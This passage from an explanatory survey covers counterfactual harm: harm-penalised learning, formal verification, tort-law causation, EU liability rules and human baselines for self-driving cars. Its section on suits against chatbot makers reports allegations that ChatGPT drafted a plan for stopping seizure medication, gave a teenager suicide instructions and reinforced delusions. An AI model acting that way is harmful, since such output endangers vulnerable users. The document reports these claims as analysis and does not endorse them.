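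Straitouri and colleagues assume what they call counterfactual monotonicity, which means that an expert who would pick the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. If this holds, a shortlist can do harm only by leaving out the right answer. Researchers can then calculate how often it would do harm, without deploying the system and risking harm to anyone, by taking cases that experts got right without the shortlist and checking whether it would have omitted the answer. But no experiment can confirm the assumption, because it concerns what one expert would choose in the same case with two different lists. Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about relying on it when the stakes are high.

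A weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, concerns only averages. It holds if experts' success rate does not fall when the list gets shorter but still contains the right answer. Researchers can test this by giving different lists to different experts, but the assumption yields a range instead of an exact figure.

Suppose experts working alone get 80 of 100 cases right. The shortlist omits the right answer in 3 of those 80 cases and includes it in 15 of the 20 that they get wrong. Harm then occurs in at least 3 cases. The maximum depends on the 92 cases in which the shortlist contains the right answer. Experts working alone get 15 of these wrong, so with the shortlist they should get no more than 15 wrong on average. At worst, all 15 mistakes fall on cases that they would have got right alone, which brings the total to 18 cases of harm.

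Straitouri and colleagues then keep average harm below a limit the user chooses by using conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how long the shortlists must be. The guarantee holds if future cases come from the same distribution as the past ones. Using people's predictions from two earlier studies, the team found a trade-off between avoiding harm and making experts more accurate.

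### Training systems to avoid counterfactual harm

A designer with a good simulator can avoid the problem of unobserved outcomes by running the same situation twice. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) do this for simulated vehicles in *Do No Harm*. A common way to train a safe agent is to keep raising the penalty for collisions until they stop. But if some collisions are unavoidable, perhaps because the vehicle starts too fast and too close to a wall, the penalty never stops rising and training becomes unstable. Vaskov and colleagues instead penalise the agent for violating a safety limit only when a default policy, braking as hard as possible, would have avoided the violation or made it less severe.

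The simulator records its random disturbances, so it can replay the last few moments with the same disturbances and the brakes on. The replay runs for four or five steps, and a learned estimate is used for the rest. The team also tried comparing only the average results of the two policies, but an agent could satisfy that comparison by crashing on dry roads, where braking would have worked, and making up for it on icy roads, where braking would have failed.

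In one test, a rover had to follow a U-shaped track without knowing exactly how slippery it was. The best agent trained with the harm constraint did harm in 2% of runs, compared with 3% to 10% for agents trained with other constraints. In a second test, which involved parking a tractor-trailer, the best agent trained with the harm constraint did harm in 11% of runs, compared with 14% to 23% for the others. The version of the harm constraint that worked best penalised the probability of harm on the rover task and the amount of harm on the parking task. Both versions are supposed to reduce harm to 0, but neither did. The method also requires knowing the disturbances, which nobody records on a real road.

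Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn from records instead of a simulator. They assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result. Even then, the records do not determine how a patient's outcomes under two treatments are related. Li and colleagues supply this relationship with a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. In the version they use, the share of patients harmed by an action, compared with a reference action, is

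Φ((r′ − r)/σ), where σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

Here r and r′ are the average outcomes of the action and the reference action, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of those outcomes. Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The researcher has to supply the correlation ρ between a patient's two outcomes, because the data cannot determine it.

The choice of ρ can change the harm rate a lot. Suppose the action is better by 1 unit on average, and both standard deviations are 1. The formula then gives a harm rate of 31% if ρ is −1, 24% if it is 0, 16% if it is 0.5 and about 1% if it is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

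They tested the method on five years of monthly records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With no penalty for harm, the learned policy had an average outcome score of 6.063 and an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. With a penalty of 3 and a ρ of 0, the harm rate fell by more than half, to 12.2%, and the outcome score fell by about 12%, to 5.324. A penalty of 7 reduced the harm rate to 6.5% and the score to 5.095.

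The results were similar when the team trained with a ρ of 0.5 or 1. However, the policy trained without a penalty has a reported harm rate of 26.8% for all three values of ρ, although the formula would normally give a different rate for each. The team therefore seems to have measured every policy with a single ρ. If so, the results show how the assumption affects what the agent learns, but not how far the true harm rate could be from the estimate.

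### Replacing harm with an average

Sawant and Stensrud recommend giving up counterfactual comparisons and instead calling a treatment harmful if average welfare is lower under it than under the existing standard of care. They call this interventionist harm, a term from earlier work by Aaron Sarvet and Stensrud. This kind of harm belongs to Pearl's second level, so an ordinary trial can measure it.

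Their main argument is that counterfactual harm can lead to inconsistent choices when there are more than two treatments. They imagine a trial of tuberculosis treatments with six possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 keep a latent infection (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (rank 2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
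| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (rank 3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

Suppose a hospital switches treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better outcome than no treatment, so the hospital adopts them. Weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones, so it switches again. Both switches follow the rule, yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

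This is a good argument against counting how many people a treatment harms without considering how badly. It does not apply to the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues, which accounts for the size of each harm. If the current treatment is always the default, their formula favours a switch only when average welfare rises by more than λ times the expected harm. Every switch therefore raises average welfare, so no series of switches can lower it overall. The formula still depends on counterfactuals that a trial cannot measure.

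Interventionist harm avoids that difficulty but requires a number for each outcome, not just a ranking. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. Sawant and Stensrud report that suitable numbers can produce any order of the three treatments. The definition also still uses the standard of care as a baseline, so an old or poor standard would make a new treatment look better.

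The two-treatment example shows most clearly what the average leaves out. Neither treatment does interventionist harm, because both raise average survival, even though treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived. If treatment 1 is the standard of care, replacing it with treatment 2 does no interventionist harm either. A regulator with only trial data couldn't have told the two apart, but a doctor who knows that treatment 2 causes fatal allergic reactions has information that the average doesn't include.

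The loss is smaller if a test can identify the allergy in advance. Among allergic patients, half survive untreated and none survive treatment 2, so treatment 2 is harmful to them under both definitions. The two definitions differ mainly when nobody can predict which individuals will be harmed.

### What a verifier can prove

A statement about what would have happened can concern a program, a world model or the world itself. A verifier can prove statements about a program or a world model, but it cannot prove that the world model matches the world.

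Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool called soid that answers questions about what a program would have decided in other circumstances. In their example, a self-driving car reaches an intersection where another car has the right of way and is signalling a right turn. The self-driving car pulls out, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. An investigator wants to know whether the self-driving car was reasonable, impatient or designed to cause crashes, and asks two questions:

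| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Designed to crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might it have waited if the other car had signalled differently? | Yes | No | No |
| If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling, would it have waited, to lure that car into its path? | No | No | Yes |

The tool translates the program into a logical formula by running it with symbols in place of particular inputs. The investigator takes the car's record of the crash and changes some of the values, such as the other car's signal or position. A solver then answers the question by considering every input that fits the description. "Might" means that the car takes the action for at least one such input, and "would" means that it takes the action for all of them. The answers are proofs because the program is available and its behaviour under other inputs follows logically from its code. But they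 cover only what the car would have decided, not whether anybody would have been injured.

To prove a claim about injuries, a verifier also needs a world model in which it can compare runs with the system on and off. Finkbeiner and Julian Siber have developed temporal logics for writing counterfactual questions about a system's behaviour over time. If the world model has an equation for each outcome, it contains everything needed to answer these questions.

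But data cannot settle every dispute about which model is right. A verifier could correctly prove "no harm" in a model where h is 0 and find a counterexample in one where h is 0.2, even though both models fit the trial. Experiments can show that a model gets the survival rates wrong, but researchers need other evidence, such as a blood test or knowledge of how the drug works, to choose between models that agree on those rates.

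### Certifying the upper bound

The verifier can instead prove a limit that holds in every model consistent with the data. For the treatment in the trial, it can certify that no more than 20% of patients are harmed. The survival rates are estimates, so the certificate should allow for sampling error. If 800 of 1,000 treated patients survived, a limit of about 22% would hold with 95% confidence.

A designer can combine such a limit with a penalty for harm, weighted by λ. In the worst case, the treatment saves 50% of patients and kills 20% who would have lived. If λ is 1.5 or less, the treatment's harm-penalised utility is at least as high as that of no treatment even in this case, and therefore for every possible value of h. At the λ of 100 that Richens and colleagues used for medicine, this holds only if the treatment harms no more than 0.3% of patients, which the trial cannot show.

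This approach can reject treatments that harm nobody. If the specification allows harm to at most 1% of patients, treatment 1 fails because the trial data are consistent with harm to as many as 20%. That upper bound equals the share of patients who die on the treatment, so certifying here that few people were harmed relative to no treatment amounts to certifying that few people died, which is an absolute test. Comparing with no treatment lowers the bound only if fewer people would have survived untreated than die on the treatment. If untreated survival were 5%, for example, at most 5% of patients could be harmed.

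The upper bound is more useful for systems that rarely have bad outcomes. If one passenger in a million dies in a certain kind of car, then at most one passenger in a million was killed by the car and would otherwise have lived.

### An AI system's own estimate of harm

An overseer might also want to know how much harm an AI system expects to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how well an observer could work this out from what the system does and what happens afterwards. It assumes that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each of the system's decisions. The observer can then use the observed outcomes to bound the harm that the model implies.

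The bounds in the paper's theorem do not match its definition of harm, which is the share of people who would have survived under the default but not under the chosen action. With 50% survival under the default and 80% under the chosen action, the theorem as printed puts the expected harm between 0.3 and 0.5. Treatment 1 is a counterexample, since it has these survival rates and harms nobody. The printed formula bounds the share of people who would survive either way. The correct range for harm is 0 to 0.2, the same as for the trial.

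The corrected result still supports the paper's broader claim that behaviour only partly reveals a system's view of harm. A system that prescribes the treatment could behave identically whether its model implies that nobody is harmed or that a fifth of patients are. The paper finds that behaviour reveals even less about a system's view of fairness under one counterfactual test, which is whether a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Any behaviour is compatible with the system believing that its decisions are perfectly fair by this test. The paper presents these limits as a reason for designers to build or recover the system's world model, so that people can examine it directly.

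## How tort law decides what caused a harm

Courts have long had to decide what would have happened if someone had acted differently, usually without a randomised trial or a causal model. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. American and English judges developed most of the rules in this section while settling disputes about injuries that had already happened. Engineers have to finish a safety specification before any injury happens, so some of the rules suit them better than others.

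### The baseline is careful conduct

Under section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. To apply it, a court has to imagine away only the wrongful part of the conduct. Earlier editions used the wording "had the actor not been negligent", so the court imagines the defendant acting carefully rather than doing nothing.

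Suppose a driver doing 50 miles an hour in a 30 zone hits a child who runs out from behind a van. The court compares the crash with what would have happened at 30, not with what would have happened if the driver had stayed at home, even though the child would then be unhurt. If the injuries would have been the same at 30, the speeding did not cause them and the driver owes nothing.

Careful conduct is therefore the default action, in Richens and colleagues' terms. If proper care required the nurse's treatment, the infusion patient who ended at 0.5 lost 0.2. If proper care required only the dose that the controller gave, the patient has no claim in negligence, even though the nurse's treatment would have left the patient better off. Beckers and colleagues objected that a default action can never do harm under this kind of definition. Courts accept that consequence in negligence cases because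 the purpose of negligence law is to decide who should pay.

An engineer can write the but-for test into a specification once somebody supplies the careful policy, but courts seldom have a complete one. The claimant usually names a precaution that the defendant left out, and the court asks whether it would have prevented the injury. A lawsuit filed in October 2026 follows this pattern, as described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan to take her off her seizure medication, and that she died about two days after the last dose. Their lawyers say OpenAI should have barred ChatGPT from giving medication advice, as it had barred it from reproducing copyrighted text.

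Those allegations are unproven, but they clearly compare what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused to give such advice, not if ChatGPT had never existed. If a warning would have been careful enough, the court would have to ask whether Wan would have heeded one. Claimants choose the precaution after the injury, when they know what would have worked, whereas people writing a specification have to choose it beforehand.

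### The two fires

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire that a railway engine may have started merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have burned the property, neither passes the but-for test. Two careless railways could then each escape liability by showing that the other's fire would have caused the same damage. The Minnesota court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

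"Substantial factor" then became a general test in American law, although it has neither a baseline nor a threshold. A verifier could not apply it until someone defined "substantial" as a number. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* describes how courts confused the test's use in cases like *Anderson* with its different use in toxic exposure claims. The Institute dropped the phrase in the Restatement (Third). The highest court in Massachusetts was persuaded by the Institute's reasons and returned to the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes (Garmisa, 2021).

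Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in 1985. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he built on a largely identical test by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and on the work of the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Under Wright's test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). The set must contain only conditions that actually existed, but it need not contain all of them.

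| Conditions in the set | Enough to burn the house? |
|---|---|
| Fire A, fire B, dry timber | Yes |
| Fire B, dry timber | Yes |
| Fire A, dry timber | Yes |
| Dry timber | No |

The but-for test compares the first two rows. Removing fire A doesn't change the outcome, so fire A is not a cause. Wright's test allows us to start from the third row, which leaves out fire B. Removing fire A then gives the fourth row, where the house survives, so fire A is a cause. The same steps show that fire B is also a cause. A third fire that arrives after the house has burned down is not a cause, because a fire can only destroy a house that is still standing.

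The test also works when no single contribution is enough. Suppose a river becomes poisonous at five units of a chemical and seven factories each release one. No factory is a but-for cause, because the other six release enough to poison the river. But any five factories form a sufficient set, and each of the five is necessary for that set to be sufficient, so all seven are causes.

Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly accept it once they learn of it. Wright is assessing his own work, but Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called his analysis the most successful and influential work in the area in recent years.

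Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) reaches the same result for the two fires with a simpler rule. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition, by contrast, counts the two fires as a cause only jointly.

Section 27 would be easy to write into a specification. Suppose two infusion pumps each deliver a lethal dose to one patient at the same moment. Neither is a but-for cause of the death. To apply section 27 to the first pump, the verifier switches off the second and runs the but-for test again. The patient would then have lived without the first pump's dose, so the first pump counts as a cause. The full NESS test takes more computation, because the verifier may have to search through every group of contributors. Seven factories form 128 groups, counting the empty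 one, and each additional factory doubles the number.

Finding that a fire was a cause doesn't settle what the person responsible for it should pay, since the house would have burned down anyway. The Institute dealt with damages in a later section. Sebok writes in *Damages* that when both causes are wrongful, both wrongdoers are liable for all or part of the loss.

### When nobody can tell who did it

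In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the claimant's direction, and a pellet from one of their guns hit his eye. Each hunter was equally likely to have fired it, so the claimant could not prove that either one had more likely than not injured him. California's highest court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Section 28(b) of the Restatement (Third) follows the same approach if the claimant sues everyone whose wrongful conduct exposed him to the risk.

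The House of Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists could not identify the responsible employer. The Lords held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied this rule to an employer that had raised a worker's risk by only 18%. On the simplest reading of that figure, the probability that the employer's asbestos caused the disease was about 15%, or 18 in 118. *Causation in personal injury after (and before) Sienkiewicz* (2018) argues that the NESS test suits cases like *Fairchild* better than the but-for test, because the exposures together may have been more than enough to cause the disease.

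For most diseases, American courts still require proof that the defendant's substance probably caused this claimant's illness. The evidence usually compares groups of people. According to the American Law Institute's draft comments, courts have generally let a jury decide the case if the disease is more than twice as common among exposed people as among others.

This rule correctly treats a rate that has more than doubled as enough to show that the exposure probably caused a claimant's illness, but such an increase isn't necessary. Suppose 10 in 1,000 unexposed people get the disease and 25 in 1,000 exposed people do. At most 10 of those 25 would have been ill anyway, so the exposure caused at least 15 of the cases, or 60%. A jury can conclude that it probably caused any one of them. If only 15 in 1,000 exposed people get the disease, the rate has risen by half, and the exposure caused between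 5 and 15 of the 15 cases. The probability that it caused any one claimant's illness could be anything from 33% to 100%. A court that requires a doubled rate rejects this claim because it treats the lower bound as the actual probability.

All of this assumes that the exposure explains the difference between the groups. Epidemiologists judge whether it does with a list of considerations called the Hill guidelines, and the draft comments include the warning that "No algorithm exists" for applying them. A specification can still include a rule for which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Certifying an upper bound on harm is such a rule, since it treats every case that might be harm as harm caused by the system. With machines, the hunters' problem is often avoidable. If every agent keeps a log of its actions, an investigator can at least find out which one took the action in question.

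### Which consequences count

The but-for test doesn't exclude remote causes, so even a careless driver's parents are but-for causes of the crash. Courts therefore apply a second limit, traditionally called proximate cause, to decide which consequences a defendant must pay for. The Restatement (Third) calls this limit "scope of liability".

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards pushed a man onto a moving train and dislodged his package, which contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales, which injured Helen Palsgraf further down the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim because nothing about the package suggested any danger to someone standing where she was. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, the oil caught fire during welding, and a wharf burned. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals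 from Australia, held that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire damage because they could not reasonably have foreseen that the oil would burn on water.

Under section 29 of the Restatement (Third), defendants are liable only for harm that results from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. In a standard example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a small child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might have shot somebody. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it.

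This rule concerns risks that can be identified before anyone acts, so an engineer can partly write it down. The specification would list the risks each precaution is meant to reduce, and only harms on that list would count as breaches. But somebody has to decide how broadly to describe each risk. In *The Wagon Mound*, it was foreseeable that spilled oil could damage the wharf by fouling equipment, but not by burning. The verdict depended on which description of the damage the judges used, and they chose it after the fire. CALI's casebook *Negligence* describes proximate cause as requiring a "policy determination".

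The rule protects defendants from paying for harms they could not have foreseen, whereas a designer who discovers an unexpected danger should remove it. A specification still needs some limit, because almost anything a system does will eventually affect who gets hurt. Counting only the risks that the world model can predict is workable, as long as the modellers keep adding new risks when they learn of them.

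The same question arises when another person acts between the defendant's conduct and the injury. Older courts often treated that person's deliberate act, including suicide, as breaking the chain of causation. Under section 29, a court asks whether the act was among the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. A landlord who promised to keep a door locked cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because burglars are the reason for the lock. Similarly, the maker of the DNA synthesizer could not avoid liability by blaming an attacker who used it to print smallpox. A verifier can handle this by treating hostile users as part of the environment, so that a proof has to hold whatever they do.

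### Rescue and reliance

If a stranger watches a child drown in shallow water and the baseline is a rescue, the stranger's failure to act is a but-for cause of the death. The claim still fails in most common-law countries because the stranger had no duty to act. Section 7(a) of the Restatement (Third), which the Tort Report (2009) quotes from an Iowa case, ties the ordinary duty of care to conduct that "creates a risk of physical harm", and the stranger created no such risk.

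Tort law makes exceptions for some relationships, for example by requiring a school to help its pupils and an employer to help an injured worker. People who created the danger, even innocently, must also help. In effect, the baseline depends on the relationship, so tort law compares a stranger's conduct with inaction but a teacher's with reasonable care.

People who begin to help without having to must then take care if carelessness would increase the risk beyond what it was before they stepped in, or if somebody relies on them. The first rule uses an inaction baseline, the risk before they stepped in. The second covers the hospital that stopped employing a night nurse after buying the infusion controller. Even if the patients would be no worse off than if nobody had ever treated them, they have lost the nurse, and the supplier would be liable for that loss if it knew they were relying on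 the machine.

An engineer could list these relationships in the specification for a device with a known set of users. This is harder for a general-purpose assistant, because a user may mention chest pains while asking for help with a spreadsheet. Whether that conversation has created a duty to respond is the kind of question courts usually answer afterwards.

### Damages for a lost chance

Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of surviving cancer if a doctor diagnoses it in time, and a careless delay reduces this to 25%. The patient dies. Of 100 such patients, 75 die after the delay, and 60 would have died with a prompt diagnosis. If the delay never saves anybody, it causes 15 of the 75 deaths. The probability that it caused this patient's death is therefore 20%, so on the usual standard of proof the family gets nothing. The other 74 families also get nothing, even though the delays caused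 15 of the deaths.

Some American courts award damages for the lost chance itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts multiplied the full damages by the fall in the chance of survival. Suppose negligence lowers that chance from 40% to 25% for 100 patients, and 75 die, 15 more than would have died otherwise. If the full damages for a death are $1 million, each of the 75 families receives 15% of that, or $150,000. Together they receive $11.25 million, which is less than the $15 million in full damages for 15 deaths. Awarding each family 20% would make the totals match. The House of Lords refused to allow such claims in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a delay had reduced a patient's chance from 42% to 25%.

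Loss of chance is the easiest rule in this section to write into a specification. The system must not lower anyone's probability of survival by more than a set amount, compared with proper care. Checking this requires only survival rates, which an ordinary trial can supply, and does not require knowing what would have happened to a particular patient. Because the rule relies only on survival rates, it shares the weakness of interventionist harm and cannot be used to distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

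### European rules for AI

Claimants who blame an AI system for an injury rarely know how it works, but the company they are suing does. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, addresses this imbalance. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants need not prove carelessness, but they must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

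Article 10 makes that proof easier. A court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court also presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

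Suppose an infusion pump has a known fault that makes it deliver too much of a drug, and a patient's blood pressure collapses. The manufacturer has to prove that the patient's blood pressure would have collapsed even with a sound pump, rather than the patient having to prove that it would not have. As in *Summers*, uncertainty about this counts against the defendant.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, so the baseline is not the best available technology. Under Article 7, a court must also consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage has failed to do so. An alarm that fails to sound would satisfy an inaction baseline, but it may well be defective. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability,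 but the injured person's own fault may reduce or remove it.

The 1985 directive still covers products already on the market. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will operate side by side for about ten years. It also reported in late October that Spain was still at an early stage of writing the new directive into national law. Germany published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

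The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is enough.

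Italy has adopted its own rule. Since 30 September 2026, its courts presume that a breach of the AI Act caused the damage in question unless the defendant proves otherwise. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* adds that complying with the AI Act, even with a certificate, does not by itself rule out liability. A formal proof of compliance presumably would not rule it out either.

### Suits against chatbot makers

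American courts have no comparable presumptions for AI, and the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, ended before anyone had to prove causation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after a long attachment to its bots. She alleged that the bots had harmed him and that the company had failed to offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The trial judge let most of the claims proceed in 2025. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the defendants, including Google, settled this case and four others in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

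In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT gave him instructions for suicide. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company denies ChatGPT caused the death and claims that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. That claim supports an argument, under the but-for test, that he would have died anyway. OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the product in breach of its terms, which is an argument about intervening conduct. This argument is weaker under section 29 if the family can show that the product was defective precisely because it might encourage suicidal users.

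An expert could rerun the model many times on Raine's logged conversations with a stricter safeguard. This would show what ChatGPT would probably have written, but not how Raine would have responded.

In a third case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions, and both estates sued OpenAI. The company asked a federal judge to stop the son's case because the mother's was already before a state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, reasoning that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. A specification that treated the two deaths as a single harmful event could not have assessed causation separately for each.

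Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 further suits in one week of October, eight by state attorneys general and five by private claimants. In December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, families were still waiting for a San Francisco court to decide whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

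## Human performance as the baseline in safety regulation

Regulators in several fields compare a new system with existing practice, which for self-driving cars means human drivers. A regulator who licenses a self-driving car has to choose the comparison beforehand and apply it to every journey the car will make, whereas a court decides after an injury what careful conduct required.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted human driving as its safety baseline. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the commission's demand for "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If the balance is positive, the commission accepts whatever risk the technology cannot remove. The rule compares total harm but does not specify which human drivers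 to count.

### Two baselines in one British law

Section 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety should be better than it would be without self-driving vehicles. The first aim uses a reference driver as the baseline, much like the competent nurse in the infusion example. The second compares road safety across the whole country with an inaction baseline.

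A fleet of self-driving cars can be safer than a careful driver without reducing total deaths, or reduce total deaths without being that safe. Suppose average drivers kill 10 people per billion miles and careful drivers kill 6. Self-driving cars that kill 8 per billion miles save lives if they replace average drivers mile for mile, but they are less safe than careful drivers. Cars that kill 5 per billion miles are safer than careful drivers, but if they are so convenient that people travel two and a half times as far, deaths rise from 10 to 12.5 for every billion miles people used to travel.

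The government published draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect. The law firm CMS expects the full regime in the second half of 2027.

The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adopting one would go beyond the international rules and delay the benefits. It also rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to test such a target, risk varies between types of road, and crash counts arrive only after the government has authorised the vehicle.

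The ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law and anticipating hazards. The government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will be as safe as those drivers. That may not follow, because a computer can fail in ways that a careful human does not. Koopman and Widen point out that a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before anyone could reverse it.

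### Which human driver

Regulators and researchers have considered at least five kinds of human driver:

| Comparison driver | Who proposed or uses it |
|---|---|
| Average, including drunk and distracted drivers | An option in the Law Commissions' 2022 report; most crash statistics |
| Careful and competent | The British Act; the UN rules |
| Never causes an accident through their own fault | Another option in the Law Commissions' report |
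| Unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding | The tenth British draft principle, for data about human drivers |
| Always attentive | A simulation model that Waymo uses |

Whether a self-driving car passes can depend on whether it is compared with all human drivers or only with unimpaired, attentive ones. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and impaired or distracted drivers account for 10% of the miles and 40 of the crashes. The other drivers have 60 crashes in 90% of the miles, which is a rate of about 67 over the full distance. A self-driving car with 80 crashes over that distance crashes 20% less often than the average driver but 20% more often than the unimpaired, attentive one.

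"Careful and competent" has several meanings. According to *Automated vehicles*, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on whether a driver is good enough to begin training as a driving examiner, which is a much stricter test than holding a licence.

The robotaxi company Waymo modeled a driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict ahead. Its researchers reported in 2022 that, in simulations of real fatal crashes, this driver avoided 62.5% of collisions when responding to someone else's mistake, while Waymo's software avoided 75%. The simulations are Waymo's own, but they illustrate that a perfectly attentive human would still crash fairly often in such situations.

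Crash rates depend on the vehicle and the road as well as the driver. Koopman and Widen report that death rates per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. They also warn of a "risk subsidy". Suppose people driving ordinary cars have 100 crashes, and people driving new cars with automatic emergency braking have 70. If a computer driving the same new cars has 90, the manufacturer can claim a 10% improvement over the ordinary fleet, even though the computer has 29% more crashes than people driving the same cars.

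### The UN rules

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It forbids them from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance uses a simulated driver to decide which collisions are preventable. After a risk appears, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise it and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds. If the simulated driver would have crashed too, the collision counts as unpreventable.

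For a slower car that cuts in, the regulation gives a formula. The system must avoid a collision if the time to impact, when the other car enters the lane, exceeds

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. The other car must also hold its speed and have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. A system that hits a car cutting in 13 metres ahead has therefore broken the rule, while one that hits a car at 10 metres has not. A verifier can check this from one run, because the authors of the regulation made the comparison with a human when they chose the numbers.

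The newer rules cover automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved them in June 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies them as Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

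Regulation 185 requires safety at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept. They could use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or a combination, with none presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same rule using different human baselines. Some flexibility is probably unavoidable, since no single reaction time suits every setting from motorways to school gates, but it means the assessor has to judge the baseline as well as the car.

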